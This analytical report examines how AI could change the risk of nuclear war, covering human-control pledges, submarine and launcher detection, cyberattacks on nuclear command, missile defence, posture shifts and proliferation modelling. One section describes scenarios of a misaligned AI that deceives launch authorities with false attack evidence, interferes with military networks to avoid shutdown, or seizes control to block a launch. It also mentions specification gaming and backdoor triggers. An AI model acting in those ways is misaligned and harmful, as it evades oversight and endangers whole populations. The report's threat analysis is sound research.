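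The American, British and French promises also cover actions critical to informing a decision. These should include at least some warning and advice, but no government has listed them. Section 1638 of the American defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also contains a statement of policy. In 2023, members of Congress had introduced a stricter bill that would have forbidden federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon.

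In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23 (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Every nuclear weapon state opposed it or abstained (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). They included China, the United States, France and Britain, even though the preamble takes note of promises by all four.

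| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Which actions are critical |
| France and Britain | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, assessment and advice |
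| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out the president's decision | The quality of the information and advice behind that decision |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight of the whole of NC3 | It is not binding, and the states with the weapons did not vote for it |

Su and colleagues found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems. At an international summit on military AI in 2024, Pakistan endorsed a non-binding text that includes a provision on human control of nuclear decisions. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN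 conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The United States wanted a 2023 declaration on military AI to include a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but dropped it after officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned it. They worried that the principle could make a nuclear attack seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it.

A promise about decisions also doesn't cover what a weapon does after launch. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would steer itself to its target after release. A human could order that release without breaking any of these promises.

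Other states would also struggle to check whether anyone keeps such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need access to some of a state's most secret software to learn how much an officer's approval means in practice. The workshop's participants feared that governments would therefore assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A state that believed this would have more reason to fear its rival's false alarms, even if no such connection existed.

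### Nuclear use caused by a misaligned AI

The dangers described so far come from AI that makes mistakes, or from people who trust it too much. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could also bring about nuclear use. Specialists in nuclear policy have studied this danger much less, and the workshop's report covers it in only a few short passages, without estimating its probability.

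Those passages start from weaknesses that researchers have already seen. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) sometimes follow the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. A warning system rewarded only for never missing an attack might learn to raise far too many false alarms. Some systems have also deceived their users in controlled experiments, and researchers have shown that an AI system can behave normally until a hidden trigger makes it act harmfully. The background papers, written in early 2025, call the agents of that time rudimentary, but consider it possible to imagine powerful ones acting outside their design with disastrous results. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

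An AI that tried to launch weapons directly would face many barriers, including human crews, launch codes, old hardware and networks with no outside connection. Deceiving the people authorized to order a launch might be easier. Convincing false evidence of an attack could lead them to give a valid order, and requiring a human decision would not prevent this. Independent sensors would help here too, provided the same AI could not influence all of them.

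A misaligned AI would have no clear reason to want a nuclear war, which would destroy power stations and data centres that it needs. It might still cause one by accident, for instance if it interfered with military networks to avoid being shut down and a government mistook the interference for the start of an attack. The workshop's participants also raised the possibility of an AI agent taking over and preventing a launch. That could save lives in a false alarm, but a government that suspected this might happen could no longer count on its deterrent.

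Under the counterfactual definition, all of the risk from this route counts as AI risk, because the route would hardly exist if AI stayed at its late-2026 level. Its probability depends less on nuclear policy than on whether developers can make very capable systems do what people intend. It is the route that forecasters are most likely to count twice, as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe.

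## AI and the survival of retaliatory forces

AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping one state destroy another's nuclear weapons or stop them from reaching their targets, even if no warning or command system used AI. It could help an attacker find submarines, track mobile missiles, disrupt nuclear command networks (NC3) by cyberattack, and shoot down any weapons the victim still launched. One large nuclear power will probably not be able to disarm another in the next 20 years or so. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable, and a state that fears a disarming strike may act dangerously even if nobody could carry one out.

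Missiles in silos were vulnerable before advanced AI and would be vulnerable without it. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press 2017) argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, partly by making weapons more accurate. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, better navigation and guidance raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% in 2017. Since silos no longer offer much protection, retaliation depends heavily on hidden weapons, and AI matters most if it helps an attacker find them.

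### Finding submarines

An American ballistic missile submarine is about 170 metres long and has tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise drowns out. Submarines have also become very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives as an example of how hard they are to detect even at close range.

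Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the threat to deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they described how AI might help find submarines. Software could combine signals from sonar, from magnetic detectors that react to a steel hull, and from satellite radar that looks for traces of a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. A pattern across all the signals could reveal a submarine even if each signal were too weak to mean anything alone.

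False alarms make it hard to find submarines. Stefanick explains that searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If a network made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms an hour. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses real submarines. AI may improve this trade-off, though it can't recover information that the ocean has scrambled. The range at which submarines can hear each other appears to be shrinking, even though sonar and signal processing have improved for decades. A submarine can hear active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine. There is no public evidence that satellite radar can reliably find submarines that stay deep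 and move slowly.

Even a perfect sensor has to come close enough. A ship that sweeps an area in parallel lines will find anything that stays still, but a submarine can move into water that the ship has already searched. The standard formula for a random search gives the chance of detection after time $t$ as

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance is 63% after one such period and 95% after three, and it never reaches 100%. A large fleet of drones would shorten $T$, but most of today's underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. The attacker would also have to keep track of every submarine it found until it had found the rest.

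Geography helps the defender too. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters near home that they protect with ships, aircraft and mines. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain there than off an enemy's coast, so better detection could help these countries find the American attack submarines hunting their missile submarines. Defenders can also deploy decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. His case is strong for the near future, but 20 years is only about a quarter of the time left until 2100.

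At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center brief. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy agrees that there was such a period but says it never made a disarming strike possible. Doing the same today would also require more attack submarines. The United States had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

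### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also put long-range missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or in cloudy weather. An attacker has to find all of them deep inside enemy territory and hit them within minutes or hours.

The search for mobile launchers suits AI better than the search for submarines. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers are easy to find because China parades them through Beijing. Engineers can train software on those pictures and use it to pick out the few images that analysts should examine. Winter-Levy notes that the attacker wouldn't need an exact location. In most unclassified models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the area where the launcher might be, so the size of that area determines how many warheads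 the attack requires.

Speed matters for this reason. If a launcher travels at speed $v$ and the last sighting is $t$ old when the warheads land, it could be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A = \pi v^2 t^2$$

Thirty minutes after being sighted, a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would make the real area smaller. Faster analysis that cut the delay to 15 minutes would reduce the circle to about 490 square kilometres, but a launcher that drove twice as fast would restore the original area. AI could therefore be very useful to an attacker, but simple measures can undo much of the gain. Decoy trucks and nets over roads cost little, and in a crisis a defender could attack the satellites that watch its roads, although this would be provocative.

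Lieber and Press's brief notes that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but would have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors today. The brief still calls finding mobile forces a major challenge. The same technology would threaten Pakistan and North Korea sooner than Russia and China, which have much more territory in which to hide launchers.

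### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An attacker could also prevent retaliation by stopping the launch order from reaching the weapons. It would have to break into the networks that carry warnings and orders, stay there undetected, and disable enough of them at the right moment. AI could help find flaws in the software and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control, and communications, and the hardest to assess, because the networks are secret and defenders will use AI too.

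Nuclear states use several networks with different software and frequencies, and some equipment is not digital. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the warheads and missiles are not connected to a network that an attacker could enter from outside. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real target, because the test might look like the start of an attack. It has to practise on a model of the enemy's system, which is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of that system.

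Silencing the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system served a similar purpose. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay could give an attacker time to destroy more submarines and launchers.

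Cyber intrusions can be dangerous long before they could support a disarming strike. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts, in a dialogue on cyber risks, worried about spying on nuclear command, control and communications and about attacks on systems that serve both military and civilian users. The victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for an attack. It may also blame the wrong country, since a third party could break in to provoke a conflict. AI that made intrusions easier would increase all these risks, even if it could not block a launch order.

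### Missile defence

A defence against intercontinental missiles must detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, work out which ones carry warheads, and hit them, all within about half an hour. AI could predict the objects' paths more accurately and compare data from several sensors to separate warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and more agile interceptors.

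The attacker keeps large advantages. A decoy costs much less than an interceptor, and submarines can fire from unexpected directions. Software that recognises decoys needs good data on what they look like, which an enemy can hide or falsify through misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in by agents.

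Missile defences are much more likely to stop every warhead in a small attack than in a large one. If each interception has an independent 90% chance of success, a defence has a 59% chance of stopping all of five warheads, but only a 0.003% chance of stopping all of 100. A system that looks useless against a full attack could therefore be valuable to a state that planned to strike first and face only a small retaliation. That state's rivals may worry about the system for this reason, even if it was built purely for protection.

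### Why a disarming strike must be nearly perfect

If an attacker has an independent chance $p$ of destroying each of $n$ weapons, the chance that none survives is $p^n$. The table gives illustrative cases.

| Target | Chance of destroying each one | Average number left | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 submarines | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
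| 100 mobile launchers | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 200 silos | 99% | 2 | 13% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly leave some intact. A victim with all three kinds of force is safer still, because even an attacker with the best odds in the table against each kind would destroy everything only 11% of the time. A single surviving submarine could be enough for a devastating reply, since one can carry up to 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's figure.

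Having few submarines makes a nuclear force more vulnerable. Satellites can see submarines in port, so only those at sea are hard to find, and Britain sometimes has just one on patrol. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying that submarine would have the same chance of destroying Britain's whole force at sea.

Analysts disagree about whether a first strike must destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to be worthwhile. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that destroying most of them is worthwhile because losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. Many academic specialists reply that even a few nuclear explosions would be so disastrous that a partly successful strike would be pointless. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly,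 because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. I find no number that could settle this, since it depends on what a particular leader would accept and how bad the alternative looked. A leader who already expected a nuclear attack, for example, might accept a strike that fell far short of destroying every weapon.

### How one breakthrough changes the odds

The table assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently. A breakthrough in detection could make that assumption false. Suppose AI found a sound that every submarine of one class makes, and that tracking them by it had a 90% chance of working on the day of an attack. The attacker would destroy all ten submarines if it worked and none if it failed.

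Each submarine would still have a 90% chance of being lost, and on average one would still survive. But the chance of losing all ten would be 90% instead of 35%. With 100 launchers and a method with a 95% chance of working, the chance of losing them all would rise from 0.6% to 95%. Real cases would fall between these extremes, since even a good method would miss some targets by chance.

The same correlation makes failure worse. An attacker who relied on one method would face all ten submarines if it failed, whereas an attacker whose chances against each submarine were independent would usually face two at most. A decoy that fooled the software once might fool it every time. A navy could test the method on its own submarines and check it against enemy ones leaving port, but it couldn't rehearse the whole attack.

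Keeping different kinds of weapons protects well against a single breakthrough, because a method for detecting submarines doesn't help find missiles carried on trucks. It would protect less well against a general advance in AI that improved the analysis of sonar, satellite images and intercepted messages all at once.

### The dispute over survivability

Lieber and Press think the trend favours the attacker. In their Belfer Center brief, they explain that states have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors have made hiding less effective, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets to destroy. They conclude that further reductions could be destabilising and that the United States should improve its own counterforce weapons. They still expect powerful countries to keep secure forces,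 but think weaker ones will struggle to do so.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that defenders will adapt, often cheaply, while the attacker has to solve every problem at once and without a full test. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, adds that AI could strengthen deception as much as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". A defender could use AI to design decoys, plan misleading movements and fill an enemy's sensors with false signals. Geist also suggests that even extremely advanced AI may lack the computing power for parts of the search, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

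Geist's argument is strongest when the defender knows roughly how the attacker is searching, because a sensor the defender doesn't know about is harder to fool. Deception can also deter an attack without hiding every weapon, because the attacker only has to doubt that it knows where they all are.

Lieber and Press mainly describe a trend, while the sceptics mainly question whether it will go far enough that a leader would dare to attack. Both can be right if America's submarines remain safe while North Korea's launchers become easy targets. The sceptics have the better case about the largest arsenals in the near future, but it weakens if one state moves so far ahead that its rivals can't respond in time.

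Winter-Levy accepts this exception. He says the key question is whether AI creates new military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. Rivals would notice millions of new ocean sensors or a vast missile defence, and would have years to react. They might not notice if a state became much better at analysing data it already had. Such an advantage could appear suddenly and stay secret, although generals would still need time to test it and a leader would have to trust it.

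### Whether AGI would break deterrence

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar, argue that the most important strategic question about AGI is whether it breaks nuclear deterrence. They say the common assumption that the winner of the race to AGI will dominate the world leaves this question out. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks.

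If deterrence survives, they argue, the winner can't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or threaten its existence. But it could become much better at winning proxy wars, since nobody would start a nuclear war over those. If deterrence fails, the world is in grave danger whoever wins, because threatened countries will take desperate measures to keep the ability to retaliate. A state that became the only one with usable nuclear weapons could dictate terms to everyone else.

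Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know whether retaliatory forces will survive advanced AI. They cite the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligent AI could find nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They consider this possible but far from obvious, and warn against imagining an AI that can do anything, however difficult. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried that a large lead in AI would make a disarming first strike possible, which could start and end a great-power war within hours.

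Their question is the right one for the worst outcomes, but there are more than two possible futures. Deterrence could fail between one pair of countries and hold between another. It could also weaken gradually, making leaders more willing to take risks long before any state could disarm a rival. And a state that is able to strike may still choose not to. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 but did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't want to start another war and didn't expect the public to accept one.

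### When the fear is mistaken

Leaders can wait out an uncertain warning if they trust their submarines to survive an attack. If they wrongly believe that an enemy is tracking every submarine, they may fire early, even though the submarines are safe.

A rival who expects this has more reason to fire first, so a crisis could become more dangerous even if submarine detection doesn't improve. Frightened states may also adopt launch on warning or build more warheads, which can make their rivals feel less secure.

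There is already concern that new technology could expose retaliatory forces. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 Chinese study that describes growing worry in China and Russia about technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that the United States should build mobile missiles because AI and new sensors could threaten its submarines. American submarines are probably the quietest in the world, so countries with noisier ones have more reason to worry. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan writes that AI able to locate submarines reliably might erode a state's trust in its ability to retaliate.

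An attacking government might also trust a flawed AI system, wrongly believe it had found every enemy weapon, and then suffer retaliation from the ones it had missed. Because the system's failure would cause this disaster, evidence that AI can't find submarines would be only partly reassuring.

Ordinary military operations could produce the same fear by accident. In a conventional war with China, the United States would hunt Chinese attack submarines, which operate in some of the same waters as China's missile submarines. China might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Those attacks didn't lead to nuclear use, but they show that a state without nuclear weapons can now threaten some of the systems that nuclear retaliation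 depends on.

A government can't easily prove to a rival that it hasn't learned to find the rival's submarines, because much of that capability would be secret software. It may not want to prove this, since some uncertainty about its abilities could give it an advantage in a crisis.

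## Changes in nuclear posture and the spread of nuclear weapons

A state that fears a rival's AI may change its nuclear posture (how many weapons it has, how ready they are and who can order their use) even if that AI doesn't work. The evidence that this has already happened is thin. Russia and China have changed their forces in ways that fear of AI could explain, but older motives explain most of the changes at least as well. AI could also affect how many states have nuclear weapons, by helping governments hide weapons programmes or helping inspectors find them.

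### Why belief is enough

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) concluded from them that AI's effect depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. A government that suspects a rival can track all its missile launchers can't wait for proof, because it might not get any until the rival attacks.

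Geist and Lohn add that a capability that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works, because it leaves everyone unsure. Participants in the workshops expected the greatest danger just after AI enables a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

Two groups disagreed about whether AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the defender would always be able to fool the software. The discussions were small and are now old, but they suggest that the people who advise governments on nuclear forces may believe in the threat more readily than some of the people who build the technology.

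The fear can also affect countries other than the intended target. The United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China worry that the same technology could later threaten their own launchers.

### Five responses and their costs

| Response | Risk it lowers for the state that adopts it | Risk it raises for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Larger arsenal | Losing every weapon in a first strike | An arms race, and fear that the new weapons are for a first strike |
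| Launch on warning | Losing missiles on the ground | War because of a false alarm |
| Delegated launch authority | Being unable to retaliate once the leaders are dead | An unauthorised launch, or a commander's mistake |
| Automatic retaliation | Being unable to retaliate if commanders are also dead, or refuse | A mistaken launch that nobody can stop |
| New delivery systems | Missile defences stopping the retaliation | Weapons that rivals misunderstand and that may be hard to recall |

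A larger arsenal is probably the safest of these responses in a crisis, since leaders with weapons to spare have less reason to hurry. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) suggests that North Korea might want more launchers if AI helped American analysts predict where its launchers were. But extra launchers help little against a breakthrough in tracking, since a method that finds 100 launchers would probably find 200. A state that fears such a breakthrough from AI therefore has more reason to build different kinds of weapons or plan to fire sooner.

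Launch on warning can seem sensible to a frightened government but make it less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy halves the yearly chance of a surprise attack but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a mistaken launch. If a government thinks a rival's AI has raised the yearly chance of attack to 0.5%, it expects the policy to cut its total risk to 0.35%. But if the real chance of attack is still 0.05%, the policy raises the total risk to 0.125%. The rival bears the extra risk too, although it may have no working tracking system. For this kind of reason, Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

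Delegation and automatic retaliation both make it less useful to kill a country's leaders. Geist and Lohn explain that the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best way to deter an attack out of the blue. But they call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving their forces to send signals. A government has to either choose one arrangement for both situations or switch arrangements during a crisis, when its rival is watching most closely.

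### Perimeter, Poseidon and missile defence

To guard against a first strike that killed them, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a system that would fire the surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, they seem to have rejected it in favour of Perimeter, which passed launch authority to commanders in the field. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that fear of a first strike can lead a state to delegate launch authority, and some evidence that even very frightened leaders hesitate to automate it.

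Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation if the leadership was killed, is poor evidence about how countries respond to fear of an adversary's AI. In the late 1980s the United States funded a project to plan attacks on Soviet mobile missiles with the AI of the time, but that AI seldom worked well outside the laboratory. Russian media report that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI, but even if this is true, it doesn't show that Russia keeps the system because of American AI.

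Russia's large silo-based missiles fit the claim better. Around 2000, Russia expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap those it had inherited in silos from the Soviet Union. It later began building a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, whose silo would be unlikely to survive a first strike without its own active defences. Geist and Lohn infer that Russian leaders lost confidence in their mobile launchers and now plan to fire during an attack instead of waiting it out. They base this partly on a long debate in the Russian military press about threats from American technology, of which AI is only one.

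Poseidon became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a briefing slide about it, apparently on purpose. Geist and Lohn think Russia wanted a last resort that could get past American defences after an American first strike. AI was part of this response because the vehicle has to steer itself underwater, where communication is difficult. Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon, which shows how easily a rival can misread a weapon meant for retaliation.

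Russian officials have publicly justified two nuclear-powered weapons, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile, by citing missile defence, not AI. In October 2025 President Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that it had run on its nuclear power unit for some time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia tests nuclear capable Poseidon super torpedo Putin says* (2025). Al Jundi's *Russia Successfully Tests Unmanned Nuclear Submarine* (2025), citing the Russian state news agency TASS, reports his claim that nothing can intercept it. Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) describes the weapon as still in development. Russia also tested the Burevestnik that month, and General Valery Gerasimov praised its ability to evade missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise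 Missile, Torpedo* (2025).

Missile defence is still the best precedent for what fear of AI might do. Geist and Lohn cite it as a technology that contributed to an arms race without working well enough to protect a country. Rivals respond to what a system might become in 20 years, partly because their own weapons take that long to build. If AI improves American missile defences, or just makes them look better, part of the next Russian and Chinese response will count as an effect of AI.

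### China's silos and early-warning system

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), China is on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although production slowed in 2024. The report also says that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then probably confirm the alert. Korda's *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) notes that this resembles American and Russian practice.

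The department thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos and believes the silos are for this kind of counterstrike. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the number, though the department may have other intelligence. The Edge Singapore reports that Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, did not comment on the details and accused Washington of seeking a pretext to speed up its own nuclear upgrades.

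China might well do all this if it no longer trusted its mobile missiles to stay hidden. The silos' locations are known, so their missiles are useful for retaliation mainly if China has a great many of them or fires them quickly. But China might also build the same things if it wanted a bigger and faster force for other reasons.

In a set of lecture slides, Zhao (2024), a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, lists missile defence, advanced sensors and cyberattack among China's technical worries. Chinese planners assume the worst, so even a small American missile defence can look threatening to them. But he argues that such worries "cannot account for the new buildup", because American capabilities did not suddenly change. This isn't conclusive, since China's fears could have grown without a sudden change in those capabilities. Still, the timing supports him, because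 independent researchers revealed the three silo fields in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the rapid advances in AI that followed.

Political motives explain more of China's nuclear build-up. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese officials say China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they turn to nuclear issues. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to keep other countries out of a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan. The department's account of the build-up does not name AI as a motive.

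China's nuclear posture may also affect its use of AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* finds that the move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to process warning data with AI. It also describes a continuing debate among Chinese experts about how far AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. Under this report's definition of AI's share, the build-up so far counts as risk that would exist without advanced AI. AI's share would include only what China adds or speeds up because of later advances in AI, along with any mistakes that new AI makes in China's warning system.

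### Whether more states would want nuclear weapons

A state without nuclear weapons might decide it needs them if AI gave a hostile neighbour a large conventional advantage. A state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons might also come to doubt that the ally would use them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, remarked that American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. If a rival's AI seemed to threaten American forces, allies might therefore doubt that America would retaliate long before the rival doubted it.

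This argument rests on deterrence theory, and there is no publicly known case of a government seeking nuclear weapons because of AI. AI could also make some states less likely to seek them, since a state that could defend itself well with AI and conventional weapons would have less need for nuclear ones.

Each additional nuclear state could raise the risk of nuclear war considerably. The nine existing nuclear states form 36 pairs, and a tenth would bring the number to 45. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, but the rivalries affect one another. China's preparations for war with the United States worry India, and India's response worries Pakistan. A new nuclear state would also start with few weapons and inexperienced commanders, so it would have some of the strongest reasons to adopt launch on warning or to delegate authority to use the weapons.

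### Hiding a weapons programme and finding it

AI could help a government that already wants nuclear weapons by replacing some of the experts it lacks. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry most about general-purpose language models, because companies improve them for commercial reasons and their scientific skill improves along with their other abilities. They report Montgomery's objection that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, but reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. Even very good advice would not supply the nuclear material, though, and the plants that make it are much easier to detect than the final work on a weapon.

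Inspectors also use AI to search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret programme, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses it to tell explosions from earthquakes. But detection has tended to improve only after a scandal. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to broader inspection powers. Allison and Herzog fear that tools for hiding programmes will improve steadily, while detection will not improve until the next crisis.

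The balance also affects how a state pursues a bomb. A state may build up civilian nuclear skills and put off deciding whether to build a weapon if detection is good, or try to build one in secret if detection is poor. A state building in secret may rush to finish if it expects to be discovered soon, so better detection can hasten a crisis as well as prevent one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025.

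### A simulation of hiding against detection

Allison and Herzog's model, published in December 2025, gives the world's ability to detect a programme a score of 50 and a government's ability to hide one a score of 20. Both scores then rise over ten years. The expected number of undetected attempts is

$$R = \int_0^{10} \lambda(t)\,[1 - d(t)]\,dt$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of secret attempts per year and $d$ is the chance of detecting one, which depends on the gap between the scores. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is $1 - e^{-R}$. The model starts with 0.05 attempts a year, based on about ten technically advanced states with a 0.5% chance each. The chance of detection never falls below 10%.

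The table gives this chance for three speeds of AI progress. "Early investment" means three large improvements in detection within six years, instead of two smaller ones within seven. "More attempts" means the yearly rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting level once hiding becomes much easier. The crossover dates for the two faster cases follow from the model's formulas.

| AI progress | Hiding ability at first doubles every | Hiding overtakes detection after | Basic case | Early investment | More attempts | Both |
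|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Attempts are nearly certain to be detected until hiding overtakes detection, and then the chance of detection falls quickly to 10%. After that, there are 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, undetected attempts a year. In the limited case this lasts 3.7 years, which gives 0.17 attempts and the 16% in the table. Even if hiding overtook detection on the first day, the basic case could reach only 36%. The jump to 76% comes from assuming that more states would try, which is a guess about politics.

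The other inputs are also uncertain. Allison and Herzog check their starting rate against secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that were never discovered. The seven-month doubling time comes from measures of general AI ability, but a model that writes better software doesn't make a nuclear plant harder to see. One of their sensitivity results also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest cases, but by their published formula it would fall by only about 6%.

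Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. It is useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, and it provides a reasonable case for improving detection early, because the same investment that nearly removes the risk under slow progress does little under fast progress. It can't be used to estimate how likely a new nuclear state is, and it doesn't estimate the chance of nuclear war. If progress is very fast, Allison and Herzog put more hope in controls on AI models and in giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons, for instance through security guarantees.

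## Faster escalation and AI advice in a crisis

A war between nuclear-armed states would probably begin with conventional weapons, and AI could shorten the time between the first shots and a decision about nuclear ones. AI could speed up the fighting, steer attacks towards systems that an enemy's nuclear forces depend on, and give leaders bad advice or false evidence. Armed forces already use AI to choose targets quickly for conventional strikes. Most of what researchers know about AI advice comes from games in which a language model plays a leader, and those games are much weaker evidence than the headlines about them suggest.

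### Fighting at machine speed

In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about one every four minutes. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that American and Israeli forces used AI to sort through potential targets, while Iran used it to track tankers and helicopters. Iranian crews brought missiles and drones out of hiding to fire them, and American drones tried to destroy the weapons before launch. One military analysis called this a "90-second war" that went on for months.

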